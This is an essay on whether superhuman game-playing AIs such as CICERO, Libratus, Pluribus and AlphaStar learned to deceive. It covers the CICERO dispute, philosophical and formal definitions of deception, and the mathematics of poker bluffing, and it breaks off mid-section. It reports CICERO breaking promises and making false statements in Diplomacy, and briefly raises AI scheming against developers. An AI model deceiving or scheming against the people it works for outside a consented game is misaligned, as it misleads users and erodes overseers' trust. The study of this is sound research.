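# Did Superhuman Game-Playing AIs Learn to Deceive?

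## The games, the programs and the disagreement

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, DeepMind and Meta built programs that play poker, Stratego, StarCraft II and Diplomacy about as well as human experts, or better. All four games reward a player whose opponent believes something false. The programs bet heavily on weak hands, keep strong pieces out of sight, send troops towards places they do not attack, and in Diplomacy sometimes agree to one move and then make another. Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as deception, and have argued mostly about CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy program. Its developers described it as largely honest, but critics who later examined its game records called it an expert liar.

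The question matters beyond games because developers now train many other AI systems in a similar way, by rewarding success at a task. The poker programs had no rule telling them when to bluff. Their developers set winning as the goal and left the programs to find a strategy. If pursuing that goal is enough to make a program mislead people, other AI systems could also mislead people who haven't agreed to play a game.

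### Hidden information, conflict and equilibrium

In a hidden-information game, players cannot see everything that matters. Poker players, for example, cannot see each other's cards, whereas chess players see the whole board. The amount of hidden information varies greatly between games. Texas hold'em, the form of poker in most of this research, gives each player two private cards, which makes 1,326 possible hands. In Stratego, a board wargame, each side secretly arranges 40 pieces, and the opponent sees where the pieces stand but not what they are. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible arrangements above 10<sup>33</sup>. StarCraft II, a real-time video game about building economies and armies, hides whatever is out of sight of a player's own forces. In Diplomacy, all the pieces are visible, and only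 the other players' private conversations and next orders are hidden.

Games also differ in how far the players' interests clash. In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains, the other loses. In two-player poker, for example, every chip one player wins comes from the other's stack. Talking to an opponent has no value in such a game, since no deal could leave both better off. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Two neighbours in Diplomacy may both gain by attacking a third, and a year later each may gain by attacking the other.

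Hidden information changes how to play well. A chess player can look for the best move and play it every time, but a poker player who bets big only on strong cards reveals their strength with every bet. Sound poker play therefore mixes actions at random in suitable proportions. Players are using equilibrium strategies (in full, Nash equilibrium strategies) when none of them can gain by changing strategy alone. The standard example, which *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) also uses, is rock-paper-scissors. Against someone who throws each shape a third of the time, every reply breaks even, so the opponent gains nothing by changing strategy. A player who favours rock still breaks even against that person, but a more observant opponent could exploit the habit.

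In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average over a balanced set of games, whoever the opponent is. This guarantee does not hold with three or more players.

### How the programs learned

Most of these programs relied on self-play, in which a program improves by playing many games against copies of itself. DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, learned the game entirely through self-play, with no data from human games.

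Simple self-play can run in circles. A rock-paper-scissors learner that meets a copy fond of rock will drift to paper, then the copies drift to scissors, and before long they are back at rock. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by changing the rewards during training. From a player's reward for an action *a* they subtracted η log(π(*a*)/π<sub>reg</sub>(*a*)). Here π(*a*) is the probability that the player chooses the action, π<sub>reg</sub>(*a*) is its probability under a fixed reference strategy, and η sets the size of the penalty. They added the opponent's matching term, which keeps the game zero-sum. Under the changed rewards play settles at one point instead of cycling. That point becomes the new reference strategy, the process starts again, and the successive resting points approach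 an equilibrium of the original game. (The proof covers the idealised method; the full-size program only approximates it.)

Theory supports the use of self-play in finite two-player zero-sum games. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the paper by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues that introduced CICERO, explains why self-play falls short once players need to cooperate. A program that has played only with copies of itself may pick up habits that no human partner shares. Earlier self-play experiments with language had produced messages that worked for the programs but that people could not understand. Members of the same team had also used self-play to train a Diplomacy program that was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did poorly in games with several humans.

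Imitation learning, the main alternative, trains a program to predict and copy what people did in recorded games. It has its own weakness, which Meta AI (2022) illustrated in announcing CICERO. If a rival writes, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!", a pure imitator might move out of Paris because messages like this come after real agreements in the human records. It might do so even though it had agreed to nothing and the move is a blunder.

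AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, first learned from human games and then trained by playing against versions of itself. CICERO also combined the two methods, but was penalised during self-play for departing too far from human behaviour.

### Poker, Stratego and StarCraft

Libratus, a poker program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon, was superhuman by any reasonable standard. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals and finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, or 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is a compulsory opening bet that players use as a unit of winnings. A strong professional wins around 5 per 100 hands against ordinary opposition, according to Provost and colleagues. *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' anecdotes by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), includes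 Brown's recollection that the team gave the professionals a log each evening of every hand Libratus had held that day, and that they still lost.

Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook (now Meta), extended the result in 2019 to six-player tables, where the equilibrium guarantee does not apply. It won more than 3 big blinds per 100 hands against professionals. Its developers called it superhuman, which is fair for its overall record. However, *SpinGPT* (2025), a poker paper, reports that one top professional finished roughly even.

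Specialised poker programs have stayed well ahead of people since then. General-purpose language models had not caught up with these programs by March 2026, when Provost and colleagues tested a range of models against their company's superhuman program. The best model lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands. Other methods are narrowing the gap. In *PokerSkill* (2026), a language model given a set of written rules, but no extra training or equilibrium-computing software, performed within the range of the specialised programs against a leading benchmark.

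DeepNash played Stratego at an expert level but was not superhuman. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked matches on Gravon, the largest online platform for the game, which put it third in the site's yearly and all-time rankings. Sokota and colleagues later judged that the best humans had remained superior. Their own program, Ataraxos, surpassed the best humans in 2025. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him.

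In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two top players, but *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, notes that it did so on a single map and through a different interface from theirs. It could click more precisely than any human using a mouse, and its view was wider than a human player's screen. DeepMind retrained it under tighter limits, and it lost a rematch to one of the two players. The restricted version then entered the public European ladder and by the end of August 2019 had reached Grandmaster, the top league, ranking above 99.8% of active players. By then it played at expert level but had not shown that it could beat the world's best players on even terms.

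Language models now play StarCraft II too, but against opponents far weaker than Grandmaster players. *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6 to plan for a faster model that picks the individual actions. The pair won both games against the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat, and lost to the next level up, which has an unfair view of the map.

### Diplomacy and its promises

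Diplomacy is a board game from the 1950s, played without dice, about Europe on the eve of the First World War. Seven players each control one power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Certain territories are supply centres, and a player wins by controlling a majority of them. If nobody does, the surviving players can agree to a draw, or the game can end at a turn limit, with players scored by the number of centres they hold.

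Each turn, the players first negotiate in private, two at a time, about anything they like. Then they all commit their orders at the same moment, one for each army or fleet. Game theorists call this kind of negotiation cheap talk, because sending a message carries no penalty and nothing the players say restricts their orders.

Players negotiate because of a rule called support. Every unit has the same strength, so a lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender. It needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player. A power can seldom get far with only its own units, especially early in the game, so it has to ask its neighbours for help and promise them something in return.

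*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case. England offers to support a German fleet into Sweden, and Germany agrees to make the move. When the players reveal their orders, Germany may have moved to Sweden, or it may have attacked the English fleet in Norway, which has used its turn to support a move Germany never made. England can't check Germany's orders beforehand or enforce the agreement afterwards, but it can refuse to believe Germany next time. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on CICERO, told Dharna and colleagues that lying in Diplomacy has to be rare to be effective, because each lie makes the other player less likely to trust the liar again.

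A second version of the game, which players call "no-press" or "gunboat" Diplomacy, forbids all talk. Programs were already strong at it when CICERO began playing the full game.

CICERO played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy between 19 August and 13 October 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Its mean score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents; seven equal players would average about 14.3% each. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played five or more. The opponents did not know during the games that one of the players was a machine. Bakhtin and colleagues called this human-level performance. That understates a score twice the average, but a league of fast games does not show that CICERO could beat the best players.

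Two years later, Wongkamjan and colleagues made a stronger claim. CICERO won 20 of their 24 games against people, which they took as strong evidence of "super-human strategy". The win count somewhat overstates its strength, because copies of CICERO filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all the players had been evenly matched. CICERO also held more supply centres on average than the humans who played the same powers, which is better evidence of its strength.

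CICERO was still the benchmark in 2025, when *DipLLM* (2025) tested a fine-tuned language model against it in the version of Diplomacy where players can't talk. Playing the full game, with negotiation, used to require a purpose-built system, but *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) introduced software that lets any general-purpose language model do it without special training.

### The dispute over CICERO

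Meta announced CICERO on 22 November 2022, when Bakhtin and colleagues published their paper on it online in *Science*. They wrote that although dishonesty is common in Diplomacy, they had reached human-level play with a program that was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They based the claim of honesty on CICERO's design, because it generated its messages from the moves it was planning to make. They acknowledged that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans.

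In August 2023 Park, Goldstein and colleagues released *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of AI systems that had, in their view, learned to deceive. The list began with CICERO and included Pluribus for its bluffs and AlphaStar for its feints. Park and colleagues read transcripts of CICERO's league games and reported promises it never intended to keep, deals it made and later broke, and outright false statements. Despite Meta's efforts, they wrote, CICERO had turned out to be "an expert liar". They defined deception by regular patterns of behaviour, without requiring a program to have beliefs or goals. *Patterns* published the survey as *AI deception* (2024) on 10 May 2024.

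In June 2024, Wongkamjan and colleagues followed with a study of new games instead of old transcripts. They recruited people from Diplomacy forums, told them that machines would be playing, and had them label the messages they believed to be lies. By the researchers' count, CICERO broke its commitments less often than the humans did, though the humans suspected it of lying more often than they suspected one another. The researchers meant this partly as a criticism, because they regard deception and persuasion as skills that a master of Diplomacy needs, and they found CICERO weak at both.

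Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides made different claims. Bakhtin and colleagues' claim was about CICERO's messages in general and the process that produced them, and the word "largely" allows for exceptions. Park and colleagues' claim was about particular games, in which they saw a clear pattern of commitments that CICERO failed to uphold, at least one of them false from the start. A low overall rate of broken promises would therefore not refute Park and colleagues, and a handful of bad transcripts would refute Bakhtin and colleagues only if they showed CICERO planning one thing while it promised another.

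## What it means to deceive, to lie and to bluff

Part of the disagreement over CICERO is about how to define deception. Park and colleagues judge a program by its behaviour, whereas many philosophers would first ask whether it meant to mislead anyone. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that seven of the 18 papers in a review of research on deceptive game programs gave no formal definition of deception.

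### Lies, and true words that mislead

Philosophers don't agree on a definition of lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition is that a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that they believe it. A lie in this sense doesn't have to be false or to deceive anyone. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing he is somewhere else. By bad luck, the comrade is there. The prisoner has still lied, though he deceived nobody about the hiding place.

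A lie needs a statement, in language or in an agreed code such as semaphore. An unmarried person who wears a wedding ring may deceive people but does not lie to them. Likewise, a large bet on a weak poker hand is not a lie, and neither is marching troops towards a town that the player does not plan to attack. Of the games these programs play, Diplomacy is the only one in which they can lie, because they negotiate in words.

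Most of the statements that matter in Diplomacy are about the future. Suppose England writes that its fleet will support Germany into Sweden and then orders the fleet elsewhere. England has broken a commitment, but whether it lied depends on what it was planning when it wrote. The promise was premeditated deception if England already planned the other move, but it was not a lie if England meant it and later saw a better move.

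People can also mislead with the truth, which philosophers call paltering. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. He has, but she went on a date with him the night before. A speaker can even use the truth to deceive a listener who expects lies. In an old joke about two travellers on a train, Pavel truthfully says he is going to Pinsk, and Trofim accuses him of saying so to make Trofim think he is going to Minsk.

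Programs can mislead in this way too. Starace and colleagues describe a deceptive character in a text-based role-playing game that used misdirection (mostly true statements and selective framing) in 95.8% of cases and made things up in the rest. They tested it on profiles that a language model had generated, not on people. Still, searching the game records for false statements would miss most of this character's deception.

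Some philosophers think the usual definition of lying is too broad. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argued in 1977 that lying is a breach of faith. In their view, a speaker must make an assertion to lie, which means speaking in conditions that the speaker believes justify the listener in taking the words as sincere. By this account, a man who tells the robber gripping his throat that he has no money is not lying, because he doesn't think the robber has any grounds to expect the truth. Don Fallis proposed in 2009 that people lie only when they believe that a norm against saying what one believes to be false is in force. He revised the proposal after other philosophers produced counterexamples.

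These accounts are hard to apply to Diplomacy, where everyone knows that the others may lie. Players still ask for promises and stake units on them, so they must think the promises are worth something. It therefore seems hasty to conclude that no norm of truthfulness is in force among them, which under these accounts would mean that a false promise is not a lie and that CICERO could not have lied whatever it wrote. The traditional definition avoids this difficulty because it depends only on what the speaker believes and what the speaker wants the listener to believe.

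### Deceiving, withholding and bluffing

On the traditional account, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a belief that one knows or believes to be false. Unlike lying, deceiving needs no words, and it has to succeed. Someone who packs a bag as if for a holiday, in order to catch a thief, deceives the thief only if the thief believes the holiday is real. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives feints in sport as another example. In a game such as StarCraft, a feint is a visible move that suggests a plan the player does not have.

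Several philosophers add that the deceiver must cause the false belief through evidence. On this view, Andrew does not deceive Ben if he operates on Ben's brain to make him believe in vampires, but he does if he convinces Ben with a book that purports to prove there are vampires in England. Moves in a game easily meet this condition, since opponents study them as evidence.

Withholding information is harder to classify. Chisholm and Feehan counted it as deception to keep someone from acquiring a true belief, for example by hiding the part of a newspaper that reports a distant earthquake. They also included letting someone remain ignorant. The philosopher James Mahon objects that this confuses ignorance with error, since not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. His view makes better sense of hidden-information games. The rules of Stratego require players to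 hide their pieces' ranks, and if that were deception, nobody could play without deceiving. Concealment, meaning keeping true information from an opponent without signalling anything false, therefore belongs in a separate category.

To bluff is to make, from a weak position, a bet or move that players usually make from a strong one. It works because most bets of that kind do come from strength. It is not obvious that a bluff deceives anyone. An experienced opponent knows that some big bets are bluffs and may know roughly how many. If she thinks a big bet has a 70% chance of coming from a strong hand, and 70% of big bets do, she is right about the odds even when she folds to a bluff. But she has still acted as though the bettor were strong when he was weak. Whether that counts as a false belief depends on how we define belief.

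### The functional definition

Park and colleagues define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The false beliefs have to follow a regular pattern, and the outcome that the system promotes has to explain that pattern. A chatbot that gets a date wrong once does not qualify, because the error is isolated and promotes no outcome. Park and colleagues argue that risk assessments should focus on whether people would call the behaviour deceptive in a human.

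In an appendix, they respond to the objection that only something with beliefs and intentions can deceive. They reply that their definition does not depend on whether AI systems have these, but they also think that today's systems may well have beliefs and goals. They rely on functionalism, the dominant view in the philosophy of mind, which holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, regardless of what the system is made of. On one version, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. If attributing beliefs and goals to a program is the best way to explain its behaviour, that is some evidence that it has them.

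Park and colleagues concede that other functionalists require more, such as meaningful internal representations that cause the behaviour. They also consider whether language models only play roles and believe nothing they say. They think this would change little, because a model can still learn to play deceptive roles.

Biologists have long used the word "deception" without requiring the deceiver to have a mind. *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* describes edible tiger moths that make warning clicks like those of chemically defended species, and bolas spiders that lure moths with the scent of a female. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, quoted in *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020), follows the biologists and calls it deception when a sender systematically gives misinformation and benefits at the receiver's expense. Park and colleagues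 don't require harm to the receiver. In a two-player zero-sum game this difference disappears, because any gain the sender makes by deceiving is an equal loss for the receiver.

Biology also offers a way to think about an opponent who knows the correct odds. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of content in a signal. Its informational content is the probability of each state of the world, given the signal. Its functional content is the state of the world that keeps both sides using the signal. Vervet monkeys run for the trees when they hear a certain call. They keep doing this because it helps when there is a snake, so the call means "snake" even if many of the calls are false alarms. A call made when there is no snake is still false, even if the monkey hearing it knows exactly how often that happens.

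A bluff looks similar. Players take big bets seriously because they usually come with strong hands, but a bluffer bets big with a weak one. The comparison is only loose, however. Shea and colleagues' formal measure counts a state towards functional content only if both sides do better in it than they would without signals, which never happens in a two-player zero-sum game. The measure suits Diplomacy better, since an honest offer of support can help both players.

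Animal researchers distinguish several kinds of deception. *Catch me if you can*, a study of wild mice, describes a four-level scale by the behavioural scientist Robert Mitchell. The first level is fixed appearances, such as the spots on a daisy that resemble female flies and attract males. The second is instinctive responses, such as a mouse freezing at the smell of a predator. The third is tricks that an animal has learned because they brought rewards, and the fourth is acts that it performs in order to deceive. Programs trained by reward fit comfortably in the third level, but there is disagreement about whether any of them belongs in the fourth.

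In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) objects that Park and colleagues' definition is too coarse to explain why a system misleads anyone. Imagine a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the machine trades and doesn't admit it, which looks like deceit even though nothing in the machine selects that output because it misleads.

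The coins' false reports serve no outcome and so fall outside the definition, which means the coins are not quite a counterexample. Shkolnikov's point about language models is harder to dismiss. A model may repeat a common misconception simply because its training text contains it. Park and colleagues include such cases in their survey, on the grounds that the model is imitating text instead of pursuing the truth. But the model doesn't repeat the misconception for its effect on the reader, and an encyclopedia with an error would mislead people just as regularly.

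They do not dispute that bluffing occurs in poker. Shkolnikov accepts it as a useful baseline, because misrepresenting a hand can raise a player's expected winnings. The paper also suggests distinguishing such cases from error by comparing falsehoods that benefit the system with falsehoods that don't. If a trading system denies trades it made when denial protects its gains, but does not admit to trades it never made, the advantage is probably shaping its reports. A system that was only unreliable would make both mistakes.

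Park and colleagues anticipated the general complaint, and replied that debates over definitions are little comfort if AI systems spread false beliefs and undermine trust. That answer is good enough for a regulator, but it is weaker for anyone asking whether training to win makes a system deceive, because that question is about why the system behaves as it does.

### The intentional definition

Under the intentional definition, a deceiver deliberately causes someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues made this idea precise for AI systems in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definition and works through an example. The definition uses causal games, which are diagrams showing how choices and chance events affect one another and what each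 player gains. Researchers can use these diagrams to work out what a player would have done if something had been different.

A signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition φ when three conditions hold:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision, D<sub>T</sub>.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

Ward and colleagues define belief and intention through behaviour, so neither definition requires a mind. T believes φ if T acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. If D<sub>T</sub> is T's actual decision and D<sub>T</sub>(φ) is the decision T would make after observing φ, the condition is D<sub>T</sub> = D<sub>T</sub>(φ) ≠ D<sub>T</sub>(¬φ).

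Whether S intends to cause a decision *d* depends on how the policy π that S follows compares with some alternative π′, such as an honest one. S intends to cause *d* if the prospect of *d* is reason enough to choose π. If *d* were guaranteed anyway, S's expected payoff from π′ would then be at least as high as its expected payoff from π. Writing U<sub>S</sub> for S's payoff, the condition is: E[U<sub>S</sub> | π′, D<sub>T</sub> fixed at *d*] ≥ E[U<sub>S</sub> | π].

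Sahbane and colleagues' example is a small war game between two players, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats, and T sees this before deciding whether to attack. T scores 1 for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong one alone, and nothing otherwise. S scores 2 if T does not attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

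The best policy for S is to defend every time, and the best reply for T is to attack only if S retreats. A weak S scores 2 by defending, because T leaves it alone, but would score only 1 by retreating, because T would attack it.

Now take a game in which S is weak and defends:

- T stays put, as it would if it had seen that S was strong, and it would have attacked had it seen that S was weak. T therefore believes that S is strong, which is false.
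- The honest alternative for S is to retreat when weak. If T were certain not to attack, honesty would earn S an average of 3, against 2.9 for always defending. S therefore defends in order to prevent the attack.
- S does not believe that it is strong, because it would have defended whatever it had observed.

All three conditions hold, so the weak S deceives T. This is true even if T knows how S plays. Since S always defends, T learns nothing from seeing it defend, and the chance that S is strong stays at 90%. T has the odds right and "believes" that S is strong only in the sense that it acts as if S were strong. On this definition, a bluff can deceive an opponent who has allowed for bluffs.

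The requirement that S not believe φ is also weaker than it sounds, because an S that defends whether it is strong or weak doesn't count as believing that it is weak, either. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI systems, sets a higher standard: a deceiver must privately keep an accurate representation of the facts while giving out false information. The war game's designers let S see its own strength, but S's behaviour alone would not reveal this. Starace and colleagues call Ward and colleagues' definition functional, which is reasonable because it refers only to what agents do.

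The main objection to definitions that require intent is that nobody can test them on a machine. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why language models are especially hard cases. A change of context easily alters what a model appears to believe, and a model may take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves intent out of its definition because researchers have not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to these models. However, a definition without intent does not capture the fear that an AI system might scheme against its developers, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out is a fear about what the system intends.

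One answer, which requires no theory of machine minds, is to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with it. Sahbane and colleagues did something close to this when they trained a simple learner to play S in the war game. The learner adopted the deceptive policy under ordinary training, but learned the honest one when they removed its influence over T's decision during training. This is good evidence that it had bluffed to influence T.

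Such experiments are easy in a toy game with two moves a side but harder with a full-size program, which would have to be retrained. But game programs are in one respect easier to examine than general-purpose language models, because researchers know which cards a poker program could see and can compare CICERO's messages with the moves it was planning.

### Consent and the rules of play

None of these definitions settles whether deceiving somebody is wrong. In a 1968 article, "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", Albert Carr defended bluffing in business by comparing it to poker. Lee's *Albert Carr on Business Ethics* reproduces the main passages. In poker, Carr wrote, "it is right and proper to bluff a friend" out of the winnings from a good hand. He argued that poker calls for cunning and hiding one's strength, that nobody thinks the worse of it for that, and that business likewise has its own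 rules.

The part about poker is convincing, because people who join a game whose rules allow bluffing can't complain that somebody bluffed. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius went further and held that nobody can lie to someone who has expressly consented to hear untruths. That seems a confusing way to put it, since agreeing to play doesn't change what a player believes about the other side's cards. It is simpler to say that the bluffer may deceive an opponent without wronging them.

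In *A Lie Is a Lie*, Sherwood (2021) denies that the excuse extends to business, and begins with an invented example. Zach sells pharmaceutical packaging machines, and a regular customer, Abe, asks him for a discount on a new model. No other customer has asked about it, and Zach's boss would almost give one away to see it in use. Zach tells Abe that other customers are very interested and that his boss will not allow a discount, but they eventually agree on 20% off.

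Sherwood argues that expecting a lie is not the same as consenting to it, just as people who live in a high-crime area do not consent to being mugged. Many business people also cannot avoid negotiating. And a business deal affects people who took no part in the negotiation: if the machine costs more, patients may pay more for their medicine. In poker, usually only the players stand to lose. These points count against Carr's view of business but not his view of poker.

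Sherwood also argues, more broadly, that if both sides openly agreed that a statement might be false, the statement would be empty and nobody would have a reason to listen. On this view, liars want to be believed, so they cannot really be relying on such an agreement. Diplomacy suggests that this is too strong. Open permission to lie makes messages less reliable, but players still find it worth negotiating, even though they all know that any message may be a lie.

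Consenting to one kind of deception also doesn't mean consenting to others. The players in CICERO's online league had accepted that a rival might lie about its next move, but it is much less clear that they had accepted being misled about whether that rival was human.

### Five questions to ask of any case

Park and colleagues' definition requires a false belief, a regular pattern and an outcome that explains the pattern. The intentional definition also requires a false belief, but one that the deceiver does not share and causes on purpose. Consent is a separate issue. Five questions distinguish these points, and their answers can differ, as they do in Zach's sale.

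1. Did the other side come to hold a false belief? Probably. Abe looked deflated and settled for 20%, although Zach's boss would have accepted far less money. Had Abe seen through the story, Zach would have lied without deceiving him.

2. Is the pattern regular? One conversation cannot show this, and an observer would need to know about Zach's other sales. Zach told a lie in the plainest sense of the word, yet without a pattern he falls outside Park and colleagues' definition.

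3. Does the behaviour persist because it pays? Zach expects praise at work if he keeps the discount small, so he has a motive. A better check would be to see whether he still invented rival customers when the price was fixed and he had nothing to gain.

4. Does the deceiver represent the truth that the words or moves depart from? Zach does, since he knows that nobody else has enquired and what his boss wants. If a colleague had told him of other enquiries and he had believed it, he would have misled Abe on that point by mistake.

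5. Did the other side accept this kind of play? Carr would say that Abe did when he started to bargain. Sherwood would say that he only asked for a discount. If they had been playing poker, there would be nothing to argue about.

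## Bluffing in poker

Decades before any program played poker well, game theorists worked out why good players bluff. The founding papers of game theory used poker to illustrate their ideas (Brown and Sandholm, 2019). John von Neumann studied a simplified game in which each player's hand is a number between 0 and 1. He found that the first player should bet the highest and lowest hands and check (decline to bet) with those in between. Bets with the lowest hands are bluffs, since those hands can win only if the opponent folds, whereas a middling hand can win a showdown without a bet.

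In 1950 Harold Kuhn solved an even smaller game, with three cards in the deck, one card for each player and a single bet. If the first player checks, the second should bet with the worst card a third of the time. Researchers still use Kuhn's game to test programs. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the three standard two-player forms of poker.

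Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave two reasons for bluffing in their 1944 book on game theory. The first is that a player with a weak hand may want to look strong. The second, which is less obvious but matters more, is that a player with a strong hand may want opponents to suspect weakness, because otherwise nobody will call.

### A pot of one and a bet of one

Suppose the pot holds 1 chip and one round of betting is left. The bettor is equally likely to have a sure winner or a worthless hand, and only the bettor knows which. The bettor can check, and the stronger hand then wins the pot, or bet 1 chip. If the bettor bets, the caller can either fold and give up the pot or put in 1 chip to see the bettor's hand.

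The bettor should bet every winning hand, since a bet never earns less than a check and earns an extra chip if the caller calls. If the bettor never bluffs with worthless hands, the caller will fold to every bet, and the bettor could then steal the pot by bluffing. If the bettor always bluffs, the caller will call every time and the bluffs will lose money. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy.

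Let *q* be the share of bets that are bluffs. Calling a bluff wins 2 chips (the pot and the bet), calling a winner loses 1, and folding earns nothing. The caller is indifferent between calling and folding when 2*q* − (1 − *q*) = 0, which gives *q* = 1/3. Winners and worthless hands are equally common, so a bettor who bets all the winners reaches this share by also betting half the worthless hands.

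Let *c* be the share of bets that the caller calls. A bluff wins 1 chip if the caller folds and loses 1 if she calls, and checking a worthless hand earns nothing. The bettor is indifferent between bluffing and checking when (1 − *c*) − *c* = 0, so the caller should call half the time.

The table shows what happens if the caller knows how often the bettor bluffs and replies as well as she can.

| Share of worthless hands bet | Caller's best reply | Bettor's average winnings |
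|---|---|---|
| None | Always fold | 0.50 |
| A quarter | Always fold | 0.625 |
| Half | Calling and folding are equally good | 0.75 |
| Three quarters | Always call | 0.625 |
| All | Always call | 0.50 |

Bluffing at the right rate raises the bettor's average winnings from 0.50 to 0.75 chips, even though the bluffs themselves earn nothing on average at equilibrium. The gain comes from the bettor's winning hands, which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's second reason for bluffing. Because the caller can't rule out a bluff, she calls half the time, and a winning hand earns 1.5 chips on average instead of 1.

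As the bet gets bigger, bluffs make up a larger share of bets and the caller calls less often. For a bet of *s* times the pot, the same reasoning gives *s*/(1 + 2*s*) as the share of bets that are bluffs and 1/(1 + *s*) as the share of bets that the caller calls.

### What the caller believes

In 400 hands of this game at equilibrium, the bettor gets, on average, 200 winners and 200 worthless hands. The bettor bets all the winners and 100 of the worthless hands, and checks the other 100. The caller therefore sees 300 bets, 200 of them made with winners. Before the bettor acts, the caller should put the chance of a winner at 1/2. She should raise it to 2/3 after a bet and drop it to zero after a check.

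Her estimate of 2/3 is correct across the 300 bets, but in each of the 100 bluffs, the bet has made her more confident of something false. Park and colleagues' definition requires that deception "systematically" produce false beliefs. Whether bluffing does so depends partly on whether we judge her beliefs one hand at a time or over the whole run.

There is a good case that bluffing counts as deception. The bettor bluffs at a steady rate of one hand in four, so the bluffs are not accidents, and they are there because they help the bettor win. If the bettor bet only winners, the caller would know the truth in every hand. Instead, she folds the better hand in about 50 of the 400 hands, as she would if she had seen that the bettor held a winner. On a behavioural account of belief, such as the one Sahbane and colleagues applied to their war game, that is enough for a false belief.

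The first argument against calling this deception is that the caller has made no mistake. She knows that one bet in three is a bluff, and when she folds she is not convinced that she is beaten. Calling and folding are worth the same to her. The bettor doesn't need her to be wrong either. A bettor who bluffs with half of their losing hands averages 0.75 whatever the caller does, even if she always calls or always folds. The bettor could announce this strategy before the game and lose nothing, whereas a liar who announced what share of their statements were lies would usually lose a good deal.

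The betting also leaves her better informed overall. One way to measure this is to square the gap between the probability she assigns to a winning hand and the truth (1 for a winner, 0 for a worthless hand). Without any betting, the squared error would be 1/4 in every hand. With betting, it is 1/9 in the 200 hands with winners, 4/9 in the 100 bluffs and zero in the 100 checks, which averages 1/6. Honest betting would reduce it to zero, so bluffing withholds part of the information she would otherwise have received.

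The case against calling bluffs deception seems stronger for this idealised game. A caller who knows the odds gets misleading evidence in some hands, but she has no systematically false belief about what a bet means. Bluffing is still more than mere concealment, because each bluff imitates the bet of a strong hand and so hides information by sending a false signal.

Real opponents aren't told how often a program bluffs. A professional who thinks it bluffs on one bet in ten, when it actually bluffs on one in three, has a false belief that persists from hand to hand, and the program may profit from it. So whether Libratus and Pluribus deceived people depends on both how the programs played and what those people believed.

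### How Libratus and Pluribus came to bluff

Libratus trained itself, starting from the rules of poker and a reward for winning money, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Poker Artificial Intelligence with Noam Brown* (2017). When Facebook AI announced Pluribus, it wrote that the program learned to win through self-play "with no examples or guidance on strategy". Since neither program learned from human games, they could not have been copying human bluffers.

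Both used versions of counterfactual regret minimisation, a form of self-play that begins with random actions. After each practice hand, the program reviews one player's decisions and calculates how much better or worse the alternatives would have done. It can do this because all the players are copies of itself, so it has access to their strategies. For each action, it keeps a running total, called the regret, of how much more that action would have earned than the strategy did. Actions with higher totals become more likely in the next round.

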